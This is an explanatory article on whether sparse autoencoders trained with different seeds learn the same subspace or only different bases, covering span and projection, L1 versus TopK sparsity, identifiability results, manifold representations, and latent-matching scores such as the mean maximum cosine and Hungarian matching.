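# Do two sparse autoencoder runs learn the same subspace or only different bases? How to tell, and what follows

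## What it means for two runs to learn different things

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to break that state into pieces a person can read, which helps them work out how the larger network arrives at its outputs. Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data often learn different lists. The second list may describe something the first left out, or it may describe the same thing using different directions.

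### Activation vectors and the autoencoder

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers, its activation vector. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries, so every token is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Individual entries rarely have a meaning that people can recognize. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper proposes superposition as the explanation. The network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which works because only a few features are present at once. If that is right, there are more directions to find than dimensions.

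An SAE looks for them in two steps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + W_{dec}\,z = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The SAE's units are called latents, and the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row for each. The encoder computes a score for every latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The result is $z$, the list of latent activations, which are all nonnegative. The decoder multiplies each decoder vector $d_i$ by its latent's activation, then adds the results and the bias $b$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction.

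This loss alone would not produce anything interpretable. An SAE with more latents than dimensions can copy its input by using hundreds of latents for every token. Training therefore has to enforce sparsity, and there are two common ways to do this.

Older SAEs add an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i z_i$, to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly activations are penalized. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs this way and kept every dictionary vector at length one. Without that constraint, training could reduce the penalty just by scaling up the decoder vectors, since doubling a vector and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that activation's penalty. The penalty is also known to pull every positive activation towards zero, including those that should be large.

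The other way is TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. The SAE is then trained on reconstruction loss alone. Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models up to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK is appealing partly because the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly and has no $\lambda$ to tune. Gao and colleagues also got better reconstructions from it at the same sparsity. The L1 penalty first made unit-length decoder vectors necessary, but they are still used without it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which adds new sparsity terms to TopK SAEs for vision models, treats them as standard practice. They also make SAEs easier to compare, because two decoder vectors of length one can differ only in direction.

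### Where the seed comes in

Below, a run means training an SAE once, and two runs differ only in the seed for the starting weights. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator that sets those weights before training. A given seed always produces the same starting weights, so changing it starts the decoder vectors in different directions, and training moves them from there.

That last condition takes some care, because a seed can also control the order of the training data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents of which 64 could be active at once. They fixed the data order separately, so all 96 SAEs saw the same activations in the same order, and any difference between their dictionaries comes from the starting weights.

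Some differences between runs are trivial. The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 12 of one run may be latent 9,041 of another, and shuffling the latents of a trained SAE doesn't change what it computes. Dead latents, which have stopped firing, also cause trivial differences. A dead latent still has a decoder vector, but no reconstruction uses it, so a mismatch there is no evidence about what the SAE learned. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents could die without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

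Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many latents in one run have no close counterpart in another, even when the order of the latents is ignored.

This is awkward for a natural reading of what SAEs do. Cunningham and colleagues describe two lists of vectors, the unknown features that the network uses and the vectors that the SAE learns. The aim is for every vector on the first list to have a near-copy on the second. Two runs that both achieved this would contain near-copies of the same features, so they would agree at least on those features. (It helps to call what the model represents a "feature" and what the SAE learned a "latent", though much of the literature uses "feature" for both.) Bricken and colleagues were more cautious, and left open whether models are made of features in any deep sense or whether features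 are a convenient description after the fact.

Gerasimov and colleagues give two possible explanations for a latent that has no counterpart in a new run. Either the direction is absent from the new dictionary, or the new run has found a different basis for the same region of activation space.

### Span, basis and projection

Two pairs of axes can describe the same sheet of paper without having an axis in common. If one pair points east and north, a second pair turned by 45 degrees points north-east and north-west. Any point on the sheet is some amount of east plus some amount of north, and also some amount of north-east plus some amount of north-west. For example, the point that lies 3 east and 1 north has coordinates 3 and 1 on the first pair and about 2.83 and −1.41 on the second.

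The span of a group of vectors is everything you can make by scaling and adding them. For example, two axes that point along different lines on a sheet of paper span the whole sheet. A subspace is a flat region through the origin that a group of vectors can span, such as a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Strang, in *Lecture 9* of his linear algebra course at MIT, defines a basis as a set of vectors, as few as possible, whose combinations give the whole space. The number of vectors in the basis is the dimension. By that definition, a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions is not a basis, because some of its vectors are redundant. Researchers use the word more loosely when they call such a dictionary an "overcomplete basis", or when they say that two runs chose "different bases" and mean only that the runs describe the same region with different sets of directions.

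If the first pair of axes instead lies on the floor of a room and the second pair on a wall, the two pairs span different planes. No combination of floor directions can produce a vector that points straight up the wall, so the second pair describes something that the first cannot.

The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the closest point to it in that subspace. Strang motivates it in *Lecture 15* as the best available approximation to the vector. For example, take a decoder vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the third number is height. Its projection onto the floor is (0.8, 0, 0), which keeps 0.64 of the squared length. A vector that lies in the floor keeps all of it, and a vertical one keeps none. To find out whether an unmatched latent from one run adds anything to a group of latents from another, one can project its decoder vector onto the span of that group and measure what fraction of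 the squared length remains.

The result does not depend on which directions describe the subspace. Put perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace into the columns of a matrix $Q$. The projection of $v$ is then $QQ^{\top}v$. Rotating those vectors within the subspace replaces $Q$ by $QR$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix, and

$$(QR)(QR)^{\top} = Q\,RR^{\top}Q^{\top} = QQ^{\top}.$$

Rotating the axes within a subspace does not affect a comparison of subspaces, but it can change a comparison of single latents. The change can be larger in many dimensions than on a sheet of paper. In two dimensions, a direction is never more than 45 degrees from the line of the nearest axis. In 64 dimensions, one can choose two sets of perpendicular axes such that every axis in one set has a cosine of 0.125 or −0.125 with every axis in the other. (The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when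 they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Someone who compared the two sets vector by vector would conclude that they had almost nothing in common, although they span the same space.

However, two groups of latents can have the same span and still differ in which activations they reconstruct well with a few latents. Span doesn't account for two constraints on SAEs. First, it allows negative amounts of each vector, but latent activations are never negative. With non-negative amounts, the north-east and north-west axes reach only the wedge between them. The point 3 east and 1 north lies outside that wedge, so an SAE would need another latent, pointing south-east, to reach it. Second, span allows any number of vectors at once, but a TopK SAE can use only $k$.

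### The possible cases

The table shows how a group of latents in run A can relate to the corresponding group in run B, with examples small enough to check by hand.

| Relation | Group in run A | Group in run B | Do single latents match? | What the spans share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) | Yes, after reordering | The whole plane |
| Same subspace, other directions | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0), (−0.71, 0.71, 0) | Only loosely | The whole plane |
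| Nested | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.6, −0.8, 0) | Only loosely | All of A's line, part of B's plane |
| Partial overlap | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0.71), (0.71, 0, −0.71) | Only loosely | One line |
| Different subspaces | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | No | Only the origin |

The three middle rows are the troublesome ones, because a comparison of single latents gives much the same verdict on all of them.

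In the nested row, run B has two latents where run A has one, and an equal mixture of B's two latents points exactly along A's direction. Something like this can happen when one SAE has a general latent and another has several specific ones in its place. Researchers call this pattern feature splitting and usually discuss it for SAEs of different sizes. A's direction lies within B's span, but each of B's vectors keeps only 0.36 of its squared length when projected onto A's line. A single overlap score can hide this asymmetry, so one has to project in both directions to see it.

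Some overlap between two subspaces may occur only because the space has too few dimensions to keep them apart. For example, two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share at least a line, even if unrelated processes produced them.

A pair of runs also need not fit a single row. The same two dictionaries may agree latent by latent on one group, use different directions for the same subspace in a second, and have nothing in common in a third. Whether the two runs learn the same subspace is therefore a separate question for each group.

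### Why whole dictionaries always overlap

Comparing the spans of the two full dictionaries gives the same result whatever the runs learned, so it can't replace comparing groups, even though it would be simpler.

In the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, each dictionary has 16,384 decoder vectors in 768 dimensions. Any 768 linearly independent vectors are enough to span the whole space. A dictionary would span less only if all 16,384 of its vectors were exactly perpendicular to some common direction. Randomly drawn vectors have probability zero of meeting that condition, and training would not ordinarily produce it. Each dictionary therefore normally spans the whole space, so projecting onto its span changes nothing and the overlap between the two spans is 1. Two sets of random vectors of the same size would also score 1.

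The setup used by Gao and colleagues is a partial exception. They subtract from each activation vector the average of its own entries before training, which confines the inputs to 767 dimensions. If the decoder vectors of two runs settled into those 767 dimensions, their spans would still coincide, but because of the preprocessing rather than anything the runs learned.

Training finds a dictionary that can approximate each activation with few vectors. Any 768 independent vectors can reconstruct every activation perfectly if all of them can be used, with positive or negative coefficients, but a good SAE comes close with 64. For a given token, the reconstruction (leaving out the bias) lies in the span of the active latents. This subspace has at most 64 dimensions, so it can differ between runs.

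The question is therefore meaningful only for groups of latents that are small enough, or concentrated enough, to leave out most of the space. The group that matters most here is the latents that reappear in almost none of the other runs, and it is not small enough. In the GPT-2 runs, it contains roughly 8 to 10 per cent of latents, or about 1,300 to 1,600. The space has only 768 dimensions, so these latents can still span all of it in the strict sense.

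They are somewhat concentrated, however. Gerasimov and colleagues computed an effective rank, a soft count of dimensions that gives little weight to directions the group barely uses. It was 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions for the latents that rarely reappear, and about 80 per cent for equally large samples of the latents that nearly always reappear. One can therefore take the leading directions of a group, the ones along which its decoder vectors mostly lie, and compare those between runs. But 59 per cent of 768 is about 450 dimensions, and any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 132 dimensions, just as two planes through the origin in three dimensions must share at least a line. The trivial overlap between whole dictionaries thus shrinks only gradually as the groups get smaller, and an overlap score for a group this large means little without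 the score for unrelated subspaces of the same size.

It is worth finding out which explanation of an unmatched latent is correct, because the answer affects whether to train more runs. Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents have clear interpretations, and inferred from this that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. If the unmatched latents point outside the span of the corresponding group in the other run, that inference is sound, and training more runs would uncover more of what the model represents. If they lie inside that span, the other run already covers the same subspace and the unmatched latents are alternative descriptions of it.

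## Why training can fix a subspace and leave the directions inside it open

An unmatched latent can lie inside the other run's span because the reconstruction loss depends only on the sum of the latents' contributions. The simplest case is an autoencoder with no sparsity rule and fewer latents than dimensions. Let its decoder vectors be perpendicular unit vectors that form the columns of a matrix $W$. Without the bias, the autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into the code $z = W^{\top}x$ (the list of latent activations) and reconstructs it as $Wz = WW^{\top}x$. This is the projection of $x$ onto the span of the decoder vectors, so any other set of perpendicular unit vectors with the same span gives the same reconstruction. If a rotation $Q$ turns the decoder into $WQ$, the code becomes $Q^{\top}z$, and the two rotations cancel in the reconstruction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming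 Training* (2026) gives this argument and adds that a linear probe on all the latents can't distinguish the two versions either. A probe with weights $a$ on the old codes gives the same outputs as one with weights $Q^{\top}a$ on the new codes.

The decoder vectors need not be perpendicular, because applying any invertible mixing to them and its inverse to the codes leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) recall the classical result that a linear autoencoder recovers the subspace in which the data vary most, but its decoder can be any set of directions that spans it. Two such runs would learn the same subspace but not necessarily the same directions within it. In an SAE, only the sparsity rule in the objective can determine the directions, and whether it does depends on the data.

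### The L1 penalty in a plane

Suppose that the activations lie in a plane, that an SAE describes them with two perpendicular decoder vectors, and that codes may be negative for now. Every rotation of the pair reconstructs every point exactly, so only the L1 cost can distinguish one rotation from another. For a point at distance 1 from the origin and at angle $\varphi$, with the decoder pair turned by $\theta$, the cost is

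$$|\cos(\varphi-\theta)| + |\sin(\varphi-\theta)|.$$

Suppose all the data lie on two perpendicular axes, as they would if each token had only one of two features. When the decoder vectors lie on those axes, the L1 penalty for a unit point is 1. When they are at 45 degrees to the axes, the penalty is 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41. The aligned pair has the lowest penalty, so two runs that both reached the minimum would learn the same two directions, up to order and sign.

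If the data are spread evenly around a circle, $|\cos|$ and $|\sin|$ each average $2/\pi$ over a full turn, so the mean penalty is $4/\pi$, about 1.27, for every $\theta$. Turning the pair raises the penalty on some points and lowers it on others by the same total amount. The final angle therefore depends on the starting weights, not on the penalty.

Most data would fall somewhere between these extremes. If half the points lie on the axes and half on the circle, the average sparsity penalty is 1.14 for the aligned pair and 1.34 for the pair at 45 degrees. The aligned pair's advantage is half what it is when all the points lie on the axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations destroy sparsity, which can turn an arbitrary basis into candidate features.

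Real SAEs have non-negative codes, so two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions. Covering the plane with perpendicular axes takes four latents, one for each direction along each axis. The sparsity penalty for a point is the same with these four latents as with two signed ones, so both results above still hold.

Non-negative codes can also determine directions that signed codes leave open. If the data fill the quarter circle between east and north evenly, the mean L1 penalty with signed codes is again $4/\pi$ at every rotation. But two non-negative latents can reconstruct these points only if the wedge between them contains the whole quarter circle, and a wider wedge increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore lowest when one latent points east and the other north.

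That holds only if the SAE has no extra latents. A unit point at 45 degrees has an L1 penalty of 1.41 if it is represented by the two latents along the edges of the wedge, but 1 if it has its own latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that an extra latent inside an already spanned subspace can lower the L1-penalised loss. For the full circle, the mean L1 penalty is about 1.05 with eight evenly spaced non-negative latents, compared with 1.27 with four. L1 thus encourages an SAE to put more latents into a plane than the plane has dimensions. Rotating all eight latents together doesn't change the mean penalty, so for data like these L1 still leaves their angles open.

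### Why TopK may settle directions less firmly

TopK limits how many latents fire but, unlike L1, doesn't penalize how strongly they fire. This difference suggests that TopK constrains the choice of basis less than L1 does, though no experiment cited here isolates the effect.

In the earlier example, the data lie on two axes and the codes are signed. If $k$ is 1, the aligned pair reconstructs every point exactly, while the pair at 45 degrees loses half of each point's squared length, so the loss strongly favours the aligned pair. If $k$ is 2, both pairs reconstruct every point exactly and the loss is zero for both. An L1 penalty would still be 41 per cent higher for the rotated pair.

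In practice a token has many features, which must share the $k$ active latents. A rotated pair that uses two latents where one would do displaces another latent, so TopK somewhat favours alignment. How much depends on how far the displaced latent would have improved the reconstruction, and with 64 latents active the weakest may contribute very little. TopK also can't favour either basis when both need the same number of latents. The point (1, 0.1), for example, needs two latents in the aligned basis and two in a basis rotated by 45 degrees, although its L1 norm is 1.1 in the first and 1.41 in the second.

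The argument does not include an estimate of how large the difference is. Trained L1 and TopK SAEs also differ in how many latents die and how well they reconstruct activations, and either difference could affect how often their latents reappear across runs.

### When the codes are unique

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation vector can have more than one sparse code. Older work on sparse coding studies when this happens. Its central quantity is the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is the zero vector). If the spark exceeds $2k$, no activation vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each.

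To prove this, suppose $Dz = Dz'$ for two such codes. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If the codes differ, some set of at most $2k$ dictionary vectors is linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* uses an equivalent condition, that any $2k$ columns be linearly independent.

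Three latents in one plane are enough to violate the condition that the spark exceed $2k$ when $k$ is 2 or more. Three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while $2k$ is at least 4. Suppose the latents point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the point to reconstruct is (2, 1). One code uses the first two latents with activations 2 and 1. Another uses the first and third with activations 1 and 1.41. Both codes are non-negative, use two latents and reconstruct the point exactly, so they have the same TopK loss. Their L1 norms are 3 and 2.41, so an L1 penalty would favour the second.

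More generally, any subspace of $r$ dimensions that contains more than $r$ latents violates the condition if $r + 1$ is at most $2k$. With $k = 64$, this applies to every such subspace of up to 127 dimensions.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, as Wang and colleagues note, so researchers use substitutes such as coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors. A standard theorem guarantees unique codes if the coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$, which is about 0.008 for $k = 64$. But by the Welch bound, any set of 16,384 unit vectors in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.035. No training run can therefore meet the theorem's condition for SAEs of the size that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. Their codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

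Wang and colleagues also report a more hopeful result by Song and colleagues: a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error satisfies a round-trip condition that implies a spark above $2k$. The condition is that decoding a code and encoding the result gives back the same code. The implication requires this for every code with $k$ active latents, including those that no token produces. Perfect reconstruction of the data alone is not enough, because the three latents above reconstruct a quarter of the plane perfectly and still have a spark of 3.

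### What would make two runs agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt this theory to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, once one has reordered the latents and flipped signs where necessary. In symbols, there is a signed permutation $\Pi$ such that

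$$\|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z$$

for almost every $x$, where $f$ and $f'$ are the two encoders. The definition doesn't mention true features, so one can test it on any pair of runs. It says something only when the two tolerances are small. It is also much stricter than agreement on subspaces: two runs that describe the same plane with axes 45 degrees apart fail it.

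Their main theorem gives conditions under which two runs must agree. The first is a version of the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sparse code $z$, with $\delta$ below 1. The reconstruction must have about the same length as its code, which rules out groups of latents that nearly cancel. The three latents in a plane fail, since activations of 1, 1 and −1.41 give a code of squared length 4 and a reconstruction of zero.

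Checking every combination of latents is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues restrict the requirement to combinations that come from pairs of inputs. They take all the latents that fire on either input and require the inequality to hold for codes that use only those latents. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property.

The other conditions concern the data. For every latent, there must be two inputs whose active sets share only that latent, which excludes pairs of latents that always fire together. Codes with the same active set must also vary in all $k$ of its directions, and the reconstruction error must be small.

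The proof uses these conditions to identify single directions as intersections of subspaces. Each active set in run A spans a $k$-dimensional subspace. If both runs reconstruct the inputs in that subspace almost perfectly, and the inputs vary in all its directions, then run B must have a subspace that nearly coincides with it. Two of run A's subspaces that share a single latent meet in one line, so the corresponding subspaces of run B must meet in nearly the same line. By the isometry condition, run B's line must lie along one of its latents. If two latents always fire together, no intersection separates them, and the proof determines only the plane they span.

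The authors later found a gap in their proof while formalising it in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The proof needs codes to vary even among inputs that also share an active set in the second run, and the original assumption was too weak to guarantee this. The corrected version requires the codes on each active set to fill a region of positive volume.

Trained SAEs are far from meeting the conditions. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations. Their measure of the isometry condition is an average squared deviation, which is zero for perpendicular latents. It was 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 for a variant trained to reduce it. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.103, so latents that fire on similar inputs in the TopK SAE overlap more than random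 ones do, and the variant removes most of the excess. However, the average can be low even when some combination of latents cancels completely, because one such combination among 80 latents adds only 0.0125 to the score.

The reconstruction condition is further from being met. For inputs of length one and $k = 40$, the formal statement requires every reconstruction error to be shorter than roughly 0.01, even if the latents were perfectly perpendicular. The TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error length of about 0.41. The theorem shows what agreement between two runs depends on, but its guarantee doesn't apply to any SAE trained on a real language model.

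It also doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds the solutions it describes. Two runs can stop at different, slightly worse solutions even when the best one is unique. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the remaining disagreement on real activations, because giving their SAE a more powerful encoder reduced its error there without making the runs agree better.

### The same dictionary with different codes

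In contrast, a second theorem in the same paper shows that there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most $k$ active latents has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. The only condition is that the reconstructions make some use of a particular plane.

The construction extends the three-latent example. It starts with $k$ perpendicular latents and adds two more in the plane of the last two, for instance along (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). An encoder can represent any point in that plane with either the original pair or the added pair. The point (1, 1), for example, has activations of 1 and 1 on the original pair, or 0.75 and 0.75 on the added pair. The other $k - 2$ latents keep their activations, so both codes have at most $k$ active latents.

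The rival encoder constructed in the paper may need negative codes. For example, it writes the point (1, 0) as 1.49 of one added latent and −0.75 of the other. But the problem also applies to SAEs with non-negative codes. Within the quarter plane between the original pair, an encoder can write each point using whichever two neighbouring latents enclose it, and those codes are non-negative and change continuously from point to point.

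This result limits what comparing dictionaries can establish, because the two SAEs here have the same decoder vectors, and therefore the same span, yet represent the same token with different latents. The result doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose latents all lie in $k$ dimensions, and the theorem allows any continuous encoder, whereas an ordinary SAE encoder is a single linear layer followed by a sparsity rule.

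### Concepts on curved surfaces

Language models seem to contain shapes like the circle in the plane example. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found days of the week arranged in a circle, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved activations along these shapes, the model's outputs changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them. They call such shapes manifolds and model an activation vector as a sum of points, one from each manifold relevant to the token.

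A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the subspace that contains it. One angle specifies a position on a circle, but it takes two directions to span the plane the circle lies in. An SAE can represent such a manifold in different ways.

One way a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold is capture, in which a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold. The group has no more latents than the subspace has dimensions, every latent is needed at every point, and the activations vary smoothly with position. Strictly, this is impossible for a circle centred on the origin when codes are non-negative, because covering a plane then takes at least three latents. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem about capture by assuming an idealised encoder that can use negative codes.

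The other way is tiling, where each latent covers only a stretch of the manifold. In the clearest form, called shattering, the stretches hardly overlap, and each latent stops firing about where the next one starts. An SAE that shattered the days of the week might have one latent for each day.

Dilution is intermediate between capture and shattering. Several latents fire at each point on the manifold, as in capture, but the set changes from place to place, as in shattering. The whole group is then much larger than the subspace requires, and no small part of it reconstructs the manifold. One can distinguish the three cases by checking which latents fire together. The latents fire together in capture, exclude each other in shattering, and show a mixture of the two patterns in dilution.

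In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, four of them present in each data point, capture was best when $k$ was about 4. With fewer active latents the manifolds shattered, and with many more they became diluted. Dilution therefore occurs at the highest values of $k$, although the latents then behave in a way that is between shattering and capture. In Llama, on average across five kinds of SAE, reconstructing a manifold well took far more latents than its subspace has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. For the manifold of calendar years, for instance, they found some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that represent the decade.

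These arrangements have different consequences for a comparison of two runs. The following predictions come from the definitions, since the paper doesn't test them.

If both runs capture a manifold, each run's group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and little else, so the two spans are nearly the same even if no single latent matches. If both runs shatter it, each complete group must still span that subspace, because the latents have to reconstruct every point on the manifold. But subsets of the two groups can span different subspaces. If a curve winds through 20 dimensions, five latents from one stretch span at most five of them, and five from another stretch may span a different five. A researcher who compares only the unmatched latents could easily be comparing such subsets.

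Diluted groups are even harder to interpret. They too must contain the manifold's subspace, but many of their latents also respond to other concepts and may point partly outside it, in directions that can differ from run to run. High overlap between two groups is therefore compatible with all three arrangements, and low overlap could just mean that the groups were incomplete.

In Bhalla and colleagues' account, run-to-run instability is natural because several bases or tilings represent the same manifold equally well, so different starting weights can lead to different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this as a geometric explanation that complements their own finding that individually unstable latents share a subspace.

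Bhalla and colleagues give indirect evidence that different SAEs can capture the same geometry with different directions. They compared SAEs of different architectures and did not isolate the effect of the seed. The SAEs' decoder vectors aligned only weakly, as did their codes on random text, but their codes on points from a particular manifold aligned strongly. This fits the idea, but Bhalla and colleagues also point out that accurate reconstruction forces the codes to preserve the manifold's geometry. We would therefore expect roughly the same result from any two SAEs that reconstruct the manifold well.

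## Scoring agreement latent by latent

Testing whether unmatched latents lie inside the other run's span first requires identifying them, using a rule for when two latents count as the same. Published rules differ enough that, for the same language model, one study reports 42 per cent agreement and another reports 0.80.

### Preparing the runs

Both runs must use the same base model, layer and activations, or their dictionaries may differ for reasons unrelated to the seed. The experimenter must also decide whether the seed sets only the starting weights or also shuffles the data. If it does both, the comparison shows how well two complete training runs agree, but it can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Paulo and Belrose vary the starting weights and keep the data order fixed. So do Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, which argues that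 consistency across runs should be a standard test of SAEs.

It's also best to leave out dead latents, because their decoder vectors usually match nothing in an independent run. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions has a cosine of only about 0.14. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that in ordinary L1 SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20 per cent were dead. If the other 80 per cent matched with an average cosine of 0.95, including the dead ones would lower the average to about 0.79.

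Duplicates also distort the comparison. Suppose run A has two latents with almost the same decoder vector and run B has one. Matching counts two matches if both of A's latents can be paired with B's, but only one if the pairing must be one-to-one. One way to remove duplicates is to go through the latents in order, keeping each only if its cosine with every latent already kept is below a threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7 when they pool latents from several runs. Within a single run a higher threshold is safer, because 0.7 also removes latents that point almost 45 degrees away from one already kept.

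The decoder vectors should have length one, so that the cosine of two of them is their dot product. It's best to enforce this during training. If you rescale a decoder vector afterwards, you also have to rescale its latent's activation to compensate, and in a TopK SAE that can change which activations are the $k$ largest.

The average activation can also inflate the scores. A cosine measures an angle from the origin, so vectors that share a large offset look alike. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured this effect on the centres of clusters of Pythia-160M activations. The average cosine between two centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation. An SAE whose decoder vectors stay close to such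 centres will look consistent across runs whatever it has learned. Ordinary SAEs are less affected because the bias $b$ can absorb the offset.

### Runs that share a starting point

Agreement between two runs is evidence about the data only if the runs started from dissimilar weights. Otherwise they may agree because training didn't move them far from where they started.

Every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. This is easy to miss because the SAEs were trained on activations from different layers, which makes them look like independent runs. Balagansky and colleagues had matched latents between SAEs from adjacent layers of Gemma 2 and found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose then learned of the shared seed from the DeepMind team and concluded that the agreement probably depended on it. Latent 500 in one layer's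 SAE may have begun with the same decoder vector as latent 500 in the next layer's. If both were dead and training never moved them, they would match perfectly.

The other case concerns a method that promised to make SAEs more stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every decoder vector to be a weighted average of points taken from the data, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. They report that this makes the dictionaries of vision models much more stable. In symbols, the decoder vectors are the rows of

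$$D = WC,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the reference points and each row of $W$ holds one latent's weights. A relaxed version lets each vector stray a limited distance from its average.

Brzozowski and Chung point out that $C$ comes from a clustering algorithm that gives the same centres in every run, and that $W$ starts as the identity matrix. Every run therefore starts with the same decoder, $D = C$. The encoder weights and the data order vary between runs, but the score compares decoders.

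Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs starting from the same cluster centres, to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. They used image activations from the vision model DINOv2 and activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, and subtracted the mean in both cases. The table gives the average cosine between matched decoder vectors, which is one minus the distance they report.

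| SAE | Decoder start | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random, different in each run | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres, the same in each run | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary TopK | Cluster centres, the same in each run | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared start agree better than the archetypal ones, so the constraint isn't needed for the high score. To test whether it helps without a shared start, Brzozowski and Chung gave two archetypal SAEs different random weights $W$ and tracked the average cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the other run. The average rose from about 0.12, roughly the chance level, to 0.65 after 50 million tokens. Two ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.83 over the same training, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

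The archetypal constraint might do better with other data, models or settings. The image data came from a single class (rabbits), the text experiments used one layer of one small model, and Brzozowski and Chung took their settings from the public example code without tuning them. But the objection to the original comparison doesn't depend on these experiments, because runs that begin with identical decoders can't show that different starting points lead to the same dictionary.

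As a precaution, one can compute the agreement score before the first training step and again during training. For independent runs, the score should start at chance level and then rise. If it starts near 1, the final score only measures how far the runs have drifted apart.

### Averaging the similarity of matched latents

The simplest score takes each decoder vector in run A, finds the most similar one in run B, and averages the cosines over A's $m$ latents:

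$$\text{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B).$$

This is the mean maximum cosine. It takes little compute, but it isn't symmetric, and several latents in A can have the same best match in B.

One-to-one matching removes both problems. It pairs every latent in A with a different latent in B so as to make the average cosine as large as possible:

$$\text{H}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B),$$

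where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

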